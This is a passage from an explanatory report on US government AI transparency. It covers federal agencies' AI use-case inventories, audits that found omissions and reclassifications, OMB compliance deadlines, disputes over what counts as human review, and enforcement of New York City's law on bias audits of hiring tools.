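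| AI-Assisted Resume Screening Tool (2025) | "potential impacts will be identified during AI Impact Assessment" | Promise of a process | Very little, since the answer gives no date |

None of these is an outcome claim. The Hurricane Score entry is the most informative because it lists two problems that staff looked for, but it includes no error rate. In the 2025 entry, the department mentioned only false positives and did not explain why it no longer mentioned bias.

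The monitoring question is multiple choice, so the Mobile Fortify answer is presumably one of OMB's set options. The same entry is more useful where ICE states that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which Customs and Border Protection operates. A single test report from ICE would disprove this claim about process, and readers can see which agency to ask for results.

The Social Security Administration comes closest to making a claim about outcomes. It says its Quick Disability Determinations model picks out applications for which a favourable decision "is highly likely". To make this checkable, the agency would only have to add the share of those applications it later approved.

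Agencies seldom mention fairness when describing the benefits of AI. Das and colleagues searched 2,821 answers about these benefits in the 2025 inventory and found words for efficiency in 45% of them and words for equity or fairness in 0.5%. When agencies had to state which demographic variables a model used, they left 34.5% of the answers blank in 2025, down from 57.6% in 2024, but the number of entries that named any variables also fell, from 65 to 36. Some agencies answered only in general terms, for example that the system "utilizes one or more of the demographic variables listed".

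Agencies reported established training for the people who act on the AI's output in only 18.1% of deployed high-impact uses, mostly at Homeland Security and the Social Security Administration. The Justice Department answered the training question "in progress" for every entry, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) always left it blank. VA also accounted for 94 of the 102 blank answers about potential impacts. It filled in most of its missing risk answers after the April 2026 deadline for complying with OMB's rules, so the blanks show that VA had not reported its safeguards, not necessarily that it had none.

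Measuring these gaps against all high-impact uses, rather than only deployed ones, exaggerates them. The 102 blanks were 44.9% of deployed high-impact entries, so there were about 227 such entries. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* counted 445 high-impact uses in all, so agencies did not have to answer the risk questions for about half of them. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* found that agencies reported an appeal process for 16 of the 445. A fairer comparison is 16 out of 227, or 7%, which is still very low.

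### Why reported growth was 70% or 105%

OMB's consolidated inventory had 710 entries for 2023, 2,133 for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025, according to Das and colleagues. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* put the increase from 2024 to 2025 at nearly 70%, while Government Executive put it at 105%. Both calculations are correct, but they use different totals for 2024. The 2025 figure is 69% higher than 2,133 and slightly more than double the 1,757 that Government Executive used.

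The smaller total appears to come from an early version of the 2024 file. ICTworks' *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) used data as of 16 December 2024, and Vota's *USA* (2026), a post on the same site, gave the total as "1,700-plus". OMB's file later grew past 2,000.

The choice of version also affects the number of uses flagged for their effects on rights or safety. Vota reported 227 such uses from the early version. FedScoop put the share at roughly 16% of the later version's 2,133 entries, or about 340 uses. A reader who used only the early version would have missed about a third of them.

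Neither percentage measures how much more AI the government used. NASA's count fell from 390 uses for fiscal year 2022 to 18, then rose to 425. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the rise came from a change in reporting, mainly the inclusion of research and development, not a major change in use. Without NASA, the increase from the larger total is 51%.

NASA's entries also make the share of high-impact uses look smaller. FedScoop reported that the share fell from roughly 16% to 12%. NASA had only one high-impact use, and without its entries the 2025 share would be about 14%.

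Another rule change lowered the total. In 2025, agencies could report common commercial tools, such as software that summarises documents, in a separate file unless the use was high-impact. Das and colleagues found that 37 of the 45 agencies in that file named Microsoft Copilot. The file has no questions about data or oversight, so the AI that federal employees use most widely is among the least documented.

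### Following the same systems from year to year

Totals do not show whether an agency changed its account of a particular system. To find out, Das and colleagues had to work out which entries across years described the same system, because the 2024 file had no identification numbers. The 2023 and 2025 files had numbers in different formats, and 704 of the 2025 entries had no number. OMB's guidance allows agencies to delete the numbers from the inventories they publish.

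The researchers first linked 2024 and 2025 entries from the same agency that had identical or nearly identical titles, which gave 1,162 matches. They then scored the remaining pairs for similarity from 0 to 1, with the title counting for 72% of the score, the description for 20% and the bureau name for 8%. An algorithm chose the best pairing within each agency, and one of the researchers checked the 186 most plausible candidates by hand and accepted 170. For example, the reviewer accepted "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90", which scored 0.51, but rejected "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool", which scored 0.48.

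The study linked 1,332 uses, or 62% of the 2024 entries. The others may have ended, or agencies may have renamed, split or merged them. If agencies that rename their systems also tend to rewrite their answers, the study will understate how much the record changed.

The linked uses included 272 that agencies had classed as rights- or safety-impacting in 2024. Agencies put 228 of these in the new high-impact category in 2025 and left out 44, about one in six. They classed 16 of the 44 as presumed high-impact but found not to be, which requires a written justification. They classed the other 28 as not high-impact, which requires no justification, and gave no reason for 18 of them.

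In the other direction, agencies moved 13 of 1,045 linked uses from neither category into the high-impact one. OMB had changed its definition, and an agency may also have changed how it used a system, so the 44 exits do not prove evasion. But agencies no longer had to answer the risk questions for a use that left the category, so readers most needed a reason in these cases. Even the written justifications were often generic. Agencies supplied 109 across the whole 2025 inventory, but only 69 different texts.

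Das and colleagues then compared the answers, using only questions that the agency had to answer in both years. Otherwise, an agency would have seemed to be withholding information when a question no longer applied. For four basic questions, including whether a system used personal information, the Justice Department supplied 89% of the answers that newly appeared in 2025, and the Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 84% of the answers that disappeared. A government-wide average would therefore mostly reflect how these two departments had filled in the form.

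In 2024 VA answered questions about the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, describing the patient data and naming race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status as inputs. In 2025 it left those questions blank. A researcher who wanted to test the score for bias could learn which groups to compare from the 2024 entry but not from the 2025 one. Sorelle Friedler, who co-wrote the study of OMB's memos, told FedScoop that VA might still be taking the same care and publishing less about it, but that the missing detail gave her "a lot less confidence".

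There is much less evidence about the safeguards. Only 26 linked uses had to answer the questions on impact assessment, independent review, monitoring and appeals in both years. For each question, nine answers disappeared, about a third of the sample. But 26 uses are too few to establish a trend, and OMB had changed some of the questions or answer options. The comparison leaves out the question on testing, which OMB had reworded.

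Das and colleagues acknowledge that they studied agencies' public accounts and did not observe what agencies did. They read closely only the entries for which OMB required the most detail on governance, or a justification for leaving the high-impact category. Their observations about wording may therefore not hold for the ordinary, lower-impact entries that make up most of the inventory.

Emma Lurie and colleagues, whose work Das and colleagues describe as the closest precedent for their own, also matched entries from 2024 and 2025. They then compared the inventory with two other federal disclosures: system-of-records notices, which agencies publish when they keep retrievable files on individuals, and information collection requests, which agencies make before asking the public to fill in a form.

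Such a comparison could expose contradictions. If an agency reported that its fraud flag used no personal information, but its notice described the flag as drawing on claimants' files, at least one of the documents would be wrong. But Lurie and colleagues found it hard to follow a system from one source to another, because systems had no lasting identification numbers, the documents described them at different levels of detail, and agencies reported to the inventory only once a year.

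### What auditors found behind the entries

Researchers who compare documents can show that an answer is missing, has changed or repeats another, but not that a test took place or was any good. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) similarly distinguishes the AI use that agencies state from what they actually do, though it describes such records as detailed and reliable. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* combined the inventories with interviews with current and former technologists from eight agencies. Interviews may explain an odd entry, but they cannot replace the test records.

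The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, can question officials and examine internal documents. Its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compared 20 agencies' inventories for fiscal year 2022 with the government's instructions and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of them. Thirteen agencies had left out required items, such as a system's stage of development or a contact. Nine had made up their own stages, including VA, which entered "FDA approved." GAO also found duplicate entries, 277 research projects that the rules excluded, and systems that agencies later decided were not AI.

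Some of these mistakes were harmless. VA officials said that none of the listed stages fitted their systems and that there was no "other" option. But filling in every field did not guarantee a full list. Justice, one of the five agencies with complete information, had listed just four uses of AI, compared with 314 for 2025. Much of that increase may be real, but GAO's check of the form could not have revealed a system that Justice had never entered.

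Later audits found such omissions. GAO (2026) reported in March that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, had omitted some of its uses of AI from its inventory. GAO recommended a quality check for inventory entries, and the IRS agreed. The Small Business Administration had told GAO for the earlier audit that it did not use AI. According to GAO, the agency published its first inventory in March 2026, and its officials could not determine why it had published none before.

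The Homeland Security audits are the most instructive on accuracy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined the two cybersecurity uses in the department's inventory, and officials told the auditors that one was not AI. The department reviewed entries before publishing them, but acknowledged that it did not confirm whether they were correctly described as AI. Readers therefore had little reason to assume that it checked answers that were harder to verify.

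GAO also examined the other system, which detects personal information so that staff do not share it unnecessarily. The department had not documented the sources of the data used to develop the system or assessed whether those data were reliable. GAO also recommended that the department document its methods for testing the system's performance, including their limitations. None of the ten fields in the 2023 inventory covered these matters, so a reader could not have discovered the problems from the system's entry.

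According to EconoTimes, GAO found in February 2026 that Homeland Security's latest inventory contained the required information. This was an improvement, but GAO checked whether the information was present, not whether the systems worked. An earlier audit by the department's inspector general found 66 AI uses on an internal list that the department had kept out of its public inventory without formal justification. OMB allows agencies to withhold entries for legal reasons, but not to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment.

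Auditors with access can also examine the checks behind a claim. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (September 2026) reported on an audit of high-impact models by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration. The audit found inconsistencies in how the IRS tracked its procedures for evaluating data quality. An agency that keeps poor records of its checks cannot easily prove that it carried them out.

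### Uses that the inventories brought to light

Before inventories were compulsory, outsiders had to search for government AI themselves. Das and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 157 uses at 64 of 142 federal agencies. An agency's own list is a much better starting point, but few countries require one. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) cites an OECD survey of 36 countries. Of these, 35 used AI in at least one area of government, but only three reported a mandatory public or internal repository of uses.

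*From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a study of how organisations use AI, treats the US inventory as close to a census because agencies have to report the AI they use. The omissions that auditors found show that it is less complete than that, and the global comparison concludes that registers do not directly mirror what governments do. Even an incomplete inventory can reveal a lot, however. The 2025 inventory lists two tools at the Administration for Children and Families, part of the health department, that look for job descriptions and grants that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes. Applicants for those grants have reason to ask how often the tools are wrong, which they could not do without knowing that the tools exist.

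Process claims can also be useful when someone compares them with a rule. Biometric Update's *FBI's AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn't keeping up* reported that, before the April 2026 deadline, outside analysts had compared Justice's inventory with OMB's requirements and found that the FBI appeared to be deploying high-impact systems faster than it was documenting the required safeguards. The analysts relied on the agency's own statements about which systems it was using and which steps it had completed, and did not need error rates.

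## What happened when the US federal rules took effect

OMB twice set a date by which agencies had to apply its minimum practices to every covered AI system or stop using the system. An agency either met such a deadline or didn't, and outsiders can compare the agency's claims with its inventory.

### From the first deadline to the second

The first date was 1 December 2024, and many agencies were already behind by then. *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans* (Tobin-Miyaji, 2024) found that only about half of the agencies had published the plans due that September, and that those plans revealed little about which systems the agencies used or whom the systems might affect. In December, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) announced that it had introduced "new and complex policies at a rapid pace" (DHS, 2024). Two months later its inspector general praised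 its progress but listed 20 areas for improvement, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025).

Nobody can say how well the first deadline would have worked, because OMB soon changed the rules. President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, though Just Security noted at the time that OMB's memo was still in effect. OMB replaced the memo in April 2025 and gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to comply. An agency with a full one-year extension of the first deadline would have had until December 2025, months after the old memo was replaced.

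The second memo kept most of the practices, so agencies had about two years to prepare. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) called this "a pretty decent runway even for government agencies".

### What agencies claimed in April 2026

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply, and some answers did not match the agencies' inventories (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

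| Agency | What it told FedScoop | What its updated inventory showed |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | It had no active high-risk uses that broke the rules | One high-impact use, software that removes personal information, with the risk answers filled in |
| NASA | Its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails | Monitoring protocols unfinished and no completed independent review |
| Veterans Affairs (VA) | It had complied | Risk answers for all 90 deployed high-impact uses. Four others moved back to pre-deployment or retired |
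| State | It had decommissioned nothing | One high-impact pilot retired. No information on appeals for the other two high-impact uses |
| General Services Administration | It had not had to end any use for breaking the rules | No risk levels for any use |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | It was still confirming the status of its uses | One use no longer high-impact. The one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
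| Energy | No reply | Two uses no longer high-impact |

NASA's claim is the clearest case of an agency contradicting itself. Readers could see the contradiction because the inventory form has separate questions about monitoring, independent review and other "guardrails". The State Department's two accounts may be compatible if its pilot had ended.

VA did the most work. It filled in nine fields for each of 90 systems, including software that helps staff review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had earlier left most of those fields blank. A patient can now learn whether VA tested the software, but not how often it misses a tumour.

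The systems that agencies stopped using are hard to count. Labor told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short, and NASA told FedScoop that it had removed such uses from its inventory, but neither gave a number. VA's four cases are more specific, but an outsider cannot tell from the label "pre-deployment" whether staff have stopped using a system.

The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services (HHS) and Homeland Security neither answered FedScoop nor posted an update. They may still have complied. Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept this as an excuse because "people knew this deadline was coming up".

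Other systems had never appeared in an inventory. FedScoop later reported that the FBI's top AI official put the bureau's approved uses at 139, more than double its public entries. According to Lawfare, records that campaigners obtained through a lawsuit showed that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) ran roughly 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23. Agencies can lawfully withhold some sensitive entries, which may explain part of the gap.

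Hardly any agency used a waiver. The Department of Energy waived the independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned, even though it had classed the tool as not high-impact and so did not need a waiver. An agency that wants to avoid a safeguard has little reason to apply for a waiver, since it can escape all seven practices by deciding that the system is not high-impact.

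### How agencies moved systems out of the high-impact category

The reclassifications at Energy and EPA look fairly harmless. Energy reclassified two versions of Microsoft Copilot, a general office assistant, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and EPA reclassified a records management system. The original labels may well have been too cautious. Across the government, researchers could trace 272 uses from the 2024 category, and 44 of those left it in 2025.

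HHS's low count is harder to explain. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* found two high-impact uses among the department's nearly 450 entries. The share was 23% at Homeland Security, 36% at Justice and 59% at VA. HHS listed both uses as pre-deployment, so by its own account the April deadline affected no system it was running. But according to the entry for one of them, an identity-checking tool, a contractor had been using it since 2024.

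None of the four uses that HHS classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024 remained in the stricter category. One of them, a tool built with Palantir, extracts details about parents from the notices that border officials send when they separate a child from its family. HHS later presumed this use to be high-impact but determined that it was not, because the tool is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points" and is not a principal basis for decisions.

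Another tool analyzes reports about the safety of children who have left the department's care. Its 2024 entry described it as recommending which reports staff should deal with first, but a very similar 2025 entry, under a new title, did not. If the software no longer ranks the reports, the new label is easier to defend. Someone with access could check this by looking at its output, but the public got a justification that Anex-Ries pointed out was "only two sentences long".

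Homeland Security used this route most. Its January 2026 inventory listed 51 active uses as high-impact, 108 as not high-impact, and 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The department therefore exempted almost as many systems as it covered. Many of the 46 belonged to ICE or Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which together accounted for over half of the department's entries, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

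One of the 46 was ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts addresses from records such as warrants. The department's reason was that the output is only "normalized address data", which officers check before acting. That description of the output is accurate, as far as outsiders can tell. But the address may determine where officers go, and the department did not say how often it is out of date or belongs to someone else.

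### Mobile Fortify, from launch to its latest entry

ICE classified Mobile Fortify, its identity-matching app, as high-impact, so the agency had to follow every minimum practice. A false match could lead agents to detain the wrong person.

ICE started using the app on 20 May 2025, less than seven weeks after OMB issued its second memo. Under the memo, agencies should test and assess such a system before they deploy it. But the deadline for adopting these practices was still more than ten months away, so ICE could argue that it had not broken the rules.

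In the January 2026 entry, as displayed in DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, ICE listed the app's pre-deployment testing as "in-progress" eight months after deployment. It gave similar answers about the impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, fail-safe and appeals. ICE said it would identify the app's potential impacts during the impact assessment. It listed greater speed and efficiency as benefits but gave no figure for either.

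ICE had until 3 April to finish the required work or stop using the app. The department published nothing at the time. In July it posted a revised inventory, dated 12 June, which listed the app as still deployed and in which ICE answered "yes" on monitoring. EconoTimes noted that the entry included neither a performance rate nor any monitoring results.

ICE had evidently made progress on paper since January, but the answers to OMB's form are undated. ICE complied if it completed the last step on 2 April, but if it finished in May, it used the app for a month when OMB's rules required it to stop. Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened, though ICE could settle the matter by publishing a completion date for each step. Anex-Ries told FedScoop there were "pretty big questions about what was happening between April and July" with systems like this.

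### Homeland Security's July revision

The revised inventory changed much more than one app. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared it with the January version. These were some of the main changes:

| Tool | Change | What the department disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity (CBP) | From high-impact to presumed high-impact but determined not to be | No reason, and CBP deleted its earlier answers on safeguards |
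| Consular Consolidated Database (used in screening visa applications) | The same | A reason: it works as an advanced search function and is not a principal basis for decisions |
| Answer Engine (airport security) | Up to high-impact | Answers on safeguards, with appeals marked "not applicable" |
| License Plate Capture and Analysis (ICE) | Back to a pilot | No reason, and ICE deleted its answers on safeguards |
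| Real-Time Language Translation Services (ICE) | From pre-deployment to deployed | The vendor, risks and mitigation, and a start date of June 2025 |
| Hurricane Score (ICE) | Retired after seven years | No reason reported |
| AI-Assisted Resume Screening Tool (ICE) | Retired within about six months | No reason reported |

Tom Bowman, also of CDT, called the traveller app perhaps "the most troubling entry in the set", because CBP had done the work and then "deleted the evidence of it". CBP may have removed the answers only because they were no longer required, but this left readers with less information for questioning the new label.

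ICE had been using the licence-plate tool since September 2025. Its deleted answers had all read "in-progress", so readers lost little information about the safeguards. But by calling the tool a pilot, ICE may have avoided most of the requirements it had not met. ICE could show that the pilot is small and short enough to be exempt by publishing an end date and the number of agents with access. Without those details, nobody outside ICE can disprove the claim.

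The translation entry is more encouraging. Bowman described it as "what a good disclosure looks like". It also showed that ICE had used a high-impact tool in immigration interviews for a year while its public entry listed the tool as not yet deployed.

Hurricane Score rated people from one to five on the risk that they would disappear while their immigration cases were pending. If the error checks that the department reported in 2024 led to the tool's retirement, they would be a good example of testing that changed what an agency did. But the department did not comment, and Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings could only guess that the score had not helped ICE as intended.

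The department then adopted a directive, effective in September, that lets its chief AI officer waive any of the department's own AI rules, including its list of prohibited uses, as FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reported. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," Bowman said. The waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so formally it cannot cancel OMB's minimum practices. But Bowman noted that these waivers have no expiry date and that the department need not tell the public or Congress about them.

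GAO found the required information in the January inventory. But in October, *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued that Homeland Security and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

### When advice becomes the basis for a decision

Most of the disputed labels depend on the argument that a person makes the decision, so the AI's output is not a principal basis for it. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, gives the fullest official version. OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* says that agencies were "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard when they considered AI for hiring. In August 2026, OPM's director advised agencies in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) that using AI to screen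 résumés, summarise candidates or even score them is typically not high-impact if officials review the material properly.

According to Kupor, an official has to examine the underlying record independently, so that the official's own review, and not just a signature, justifies the decision. The test is "functional, not formal". If officials approve the AI's output without looking at the applicant's documents, the use is high-impact regardless of the procedure manual. The same applies if an official rejects someone for a written reason that merely restates the AI's, or if nobody can trace a score back to the agency's criteria and the applicant's answers.

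This is a much better argument than the two-sentence justifications in the inventories, and an agency could fail Kupor's test. But the memo is only advice from OPM, which consulted OMB, and each agency still makes its own determination.

Critics object that an AI's advice can shape a decision without making it. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer instructions but warned that a tool could have "a really significant impact on an outcome" and still fall outside the safeguards. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026), Froude, an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, argues that an official who has seen an AI's output cannot review the case as if the AI had never given one.

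Froude's main example is a surveillance tower at the border. Its software detects people, vehicles and animals, and alerts agents to anything it classifies as a person. Homeland Security says the tower is not high-impact because the AI "merely alerts" agents to an item. Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go. The department has a fair point if agents can tell from the image whether it shows a person. But Froude is right that they would not have gone to that spot without the alert.

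Kupor uses "basis" to mean whatever justifies the decision, while the critics use it to mean whatever caused it. Suppose an AI summary leaves out a year of an applicant's relevant experience. The official opens the file, skims it with the summary in mind, agrees that the applicant falls short and cites the file. The decision has a justification in the record, but the official might have decided differently without the summary.

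Kupor partly closes this gap by adding a condition about cause. The official must be able to "reach the same result on review of the source documents themselves". An agency could test this factual claim in two ways.

One way to check whether the AI is changing decisions is to have a second official decide a random sample of files without seeing its output. Officials sometimes disagree anyway, so the agency first needs to know how often two officials disagree when neither uses AI. Suppose that figure is 8%. If officials who see the AI's output disagree with unaided colleagues on 9% of files, the AI is probably not changing many decisions. If they disagree on 25%, and the extra disagreements mostly follow the AI's advice, it is changing many.

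The other way is to plant errors, for example by putting 50 test applications from qualified people into the queue, each with a false AI recommendation to reject. If officials catch 45, their review is a real check, but if they catch 10, they are mostly approving what the AI recommends. The rate at which officials overrule the AI would not be enough on its own, because a rate of 2% could mean that the AI is nearly always right or that nobody is checking.

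Kupor asks agencies to establish accuracy through sampling, with particular attention to rejections, but sets no sample size or error rate. The model text for agencies includes a promise to revisit the decision if testing or audits show that the review is "not functioning as documented". An agency that adopts this wording has named the kind of evidence that would prove it wrong, but to make the claim checkable, it would also have to specify how many planted errors officials may miss.

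### How much review agencies can afford

Independent review takes time, and OPM is promoting AI largely to save time. The government takes 87 days on average to hire someone, and its target is 80. Suppose an office receives 2,000 applications and needs 15 minutes to review each one carefully, for a total of 500 hours. If the office reports that AI has cut this to 100 hours, officials are spending three minutes on each application, and it is hard to believe they are reading what Kupor calls "the entirety of the package". A good tool can speed up honest checking by pointing officials to the right page, so the saving does not prove that they aren't really reviewing the applications. But an office that claims both a large saving and independent review should have evidence that its officials still catch mistakes.

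Some officials doubt that agencies have the staff to keep humans overseeing AI. Rudolf Rojas, an IT and security manager at the Agriculture Department, told a conference in October that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after cuts. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He was talking about AI agents for IT work, not hiring or benefits, and would let them run alone only with minimal privileges and "a really good risk management framework". At the same event, an adviser to CBP's chief information officer favoured keeping humans involved.

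The Agriculture Department may not meet Rojas's condition. Its inspector general (USDA OIG, 2026) reported in May that the department had not adequately carried out risk assessments for all its AI uses and did not fully comply with federal AI standards. The inspector general blamed a process that put adopting AI ahead of the controls. One official's remarks don't show how other agencies review decisions, but they suggest that the claim "a human reviews every output" is worth checking against staffing and workload.

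### The Small Business Administration's fraud pilot

An inspector general has also rejected an agency's principal-basis argument in a specific case. The Small Business Administration (SBA) signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir in January 2026 for a fraud-prevention pilot, and said in July that it was expanding its work with the company on fraud in pandemic relief loans. In September, the SBA's inspector general examined a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans, found that it was missing from the agency's inventory, and judged it high-impact. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported that SBA managers disagreed, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent.

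The invented fraud flag would cause almost exactly this dispute. The inspector general also found that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses, so the managers' view did not rest on any standard procedure. The agency accepted all six recommendations, including one to create such a process, but this does not commit it to reclassifying the pilot.

SBA's earlier statement to GAO that it did not use AI was also unreliable. FedScoop, citing a later GAO review, reported that the agency had used machine learning to prevent fraud in pandemic loans since at least 2021. No one publicly corrected the statement for years.

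### Whether anyone imposed a consequence

No agency is known to have been penalized by OMB, a court or Congress for missing either deadline. OMB is also not publicly known to have ordered an agency to switch off a noncompliant system, though it may have pressed agencies in private.

Courts have had little opportunity to enforce the memo because it gives the public no rights. Someone whom Mobile Fortify misidentified could not sue simply because ICE had skipped a step the memo requires. Lawsuits have, however, forced the release of records about ICE's unlisted tools. In May, the House Small Business Committee advanced a bill that would require the SBA to report on its AI use every year, though the agency already had to publish an annual inventory.

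In some cases, agencies retired tools, filled in blanks and, at least once, reclassified a system as high-impact. Journalists' questions and the deadline probably contributed, although most agencies did not explain their decisions. The public accounts do not connect any of the retirements to a measured error rate or a gap between groups.

Inspectors general can see the internal evidence, but they can only recommend changes. HHS may be the next test of their influence, as its inspector general has announced an *Audit of HHS Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. HHS exempted 13 uses that it had presumed to be high-impact, and auditors could compare those exemptions with what staff do with the output.

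## Laws that fix a metric or demand proof of a claim

The public bodies discussed so far mostly choose what to measure and publish, but some private firms in the US have less freedom. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a particular measure of bias, and consumer protection law requires companies to have evidence for their advertising claims.

### New York City's impact ratio

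New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring and promotion. Every year, the employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity, and must post a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell candidates that it uses the tool. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

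The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. The auditor does this for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for each combination of the two. Suppose a tool picks interview candidates from 2,000 applicants in two ethnic groups, A and B:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
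| Men, group A | 500 | 200 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women, group A | 500 | 180 | 36% | 0.90 |
| Men, group B | 500 | 180 | 36% | 0.90 |
| Women, group B | 500 | 150 | 30% | 0.75 |

The tool selects 38% of all men and 33% of all women, a ratio of 0.87. The ratio between the two ethnic groups is also 0.87. Women in group B fall below the four-fifths line of 0.8, but this shows only when sex and ethnicity are combined. An employer free to choose its own comparisons might have made only the first two.

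Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so neither 0.75 nor 0.2 would violate it. The employer only has to publish the figure. Other discrimination laws still apply, however, so a rejected applicant could use the published figure in a lawsuit.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the law also does not specify how auditors get access to the algorithm, what evidence they collect or how they should interpret it. Employers may leave out data from certain periods if they disclose this. They may also pool their data with that of other companies using the same vendor's tool, so a published ratio may mostly describe those companies' applicants.

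### What employers published

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for the audits and notices. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers as if they were applying for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers drew most of the sample from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it represents professional jobs better than work in shops or warehouses.

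| | Employers | Audits found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The study could not establish that this was mass evasion, though it looks like it. The law applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can run the same software on similar applicants, and only the one that gives the score more weight than any other criterion needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders can't see how it makes decisions.

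An employer without a public audit might not use such a tool, or it might think its tool is out of scope, be waiting for an auditor, or be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", where researchers can count the employers that comply but not the ones that break the law. Of the 26 employers that replied when the researchers and Consumer Reports wrote to them, 23 said the law did not apply to them. US agencies can use much the same argument when they decide that an AI system is not a "principal basis" for a decision.

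Only nine of 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools on the market, if not most, fall below that threshold. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups, and did not reply when the researchers asked about it.

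Employers have a plausible reason to hide such results. A single violation lasting a whole year costs at most $547,500, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost more. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that employers published selectively, but selective publication is the most likely explanation for the gap between the public figures and what auditors described. The public figures are therefore weak evidence about the typical hiring tool in New York.

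Employers also left out 20% of the ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups, because the city lets them exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The rule is meant to avoid publishing noise, but a minimum number of people would work better than a percentage. An employer with 50,000 applicants may exclude a group of 999, which is large enough for a useful estimate, while one with 200 applicants has to report on a group of four.

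### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of DCWP's first two years of enforcement. DCWP had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

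The difference is striking because the task was fairly easy. All 32 companies came from lists of employers known to have published an audit, so DCWP did not have to work out which employers the law covered. It only had to compare a public document with a list of requirements. Yet its staff had not used the department's enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The violations are only "possible" because the Comptroller does not rule on individual employers. The review also could not show how many companies had failed to publish a required audit.

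DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find those companies, but applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know exists. Even those who tried to complain might not get through, since three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the matter up with the employer.

DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it would not commit to looking for violations without a complaint or to fully investigating the ones the Comptroller had identified. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak because a department that waits for complaints would see little evidence either way.

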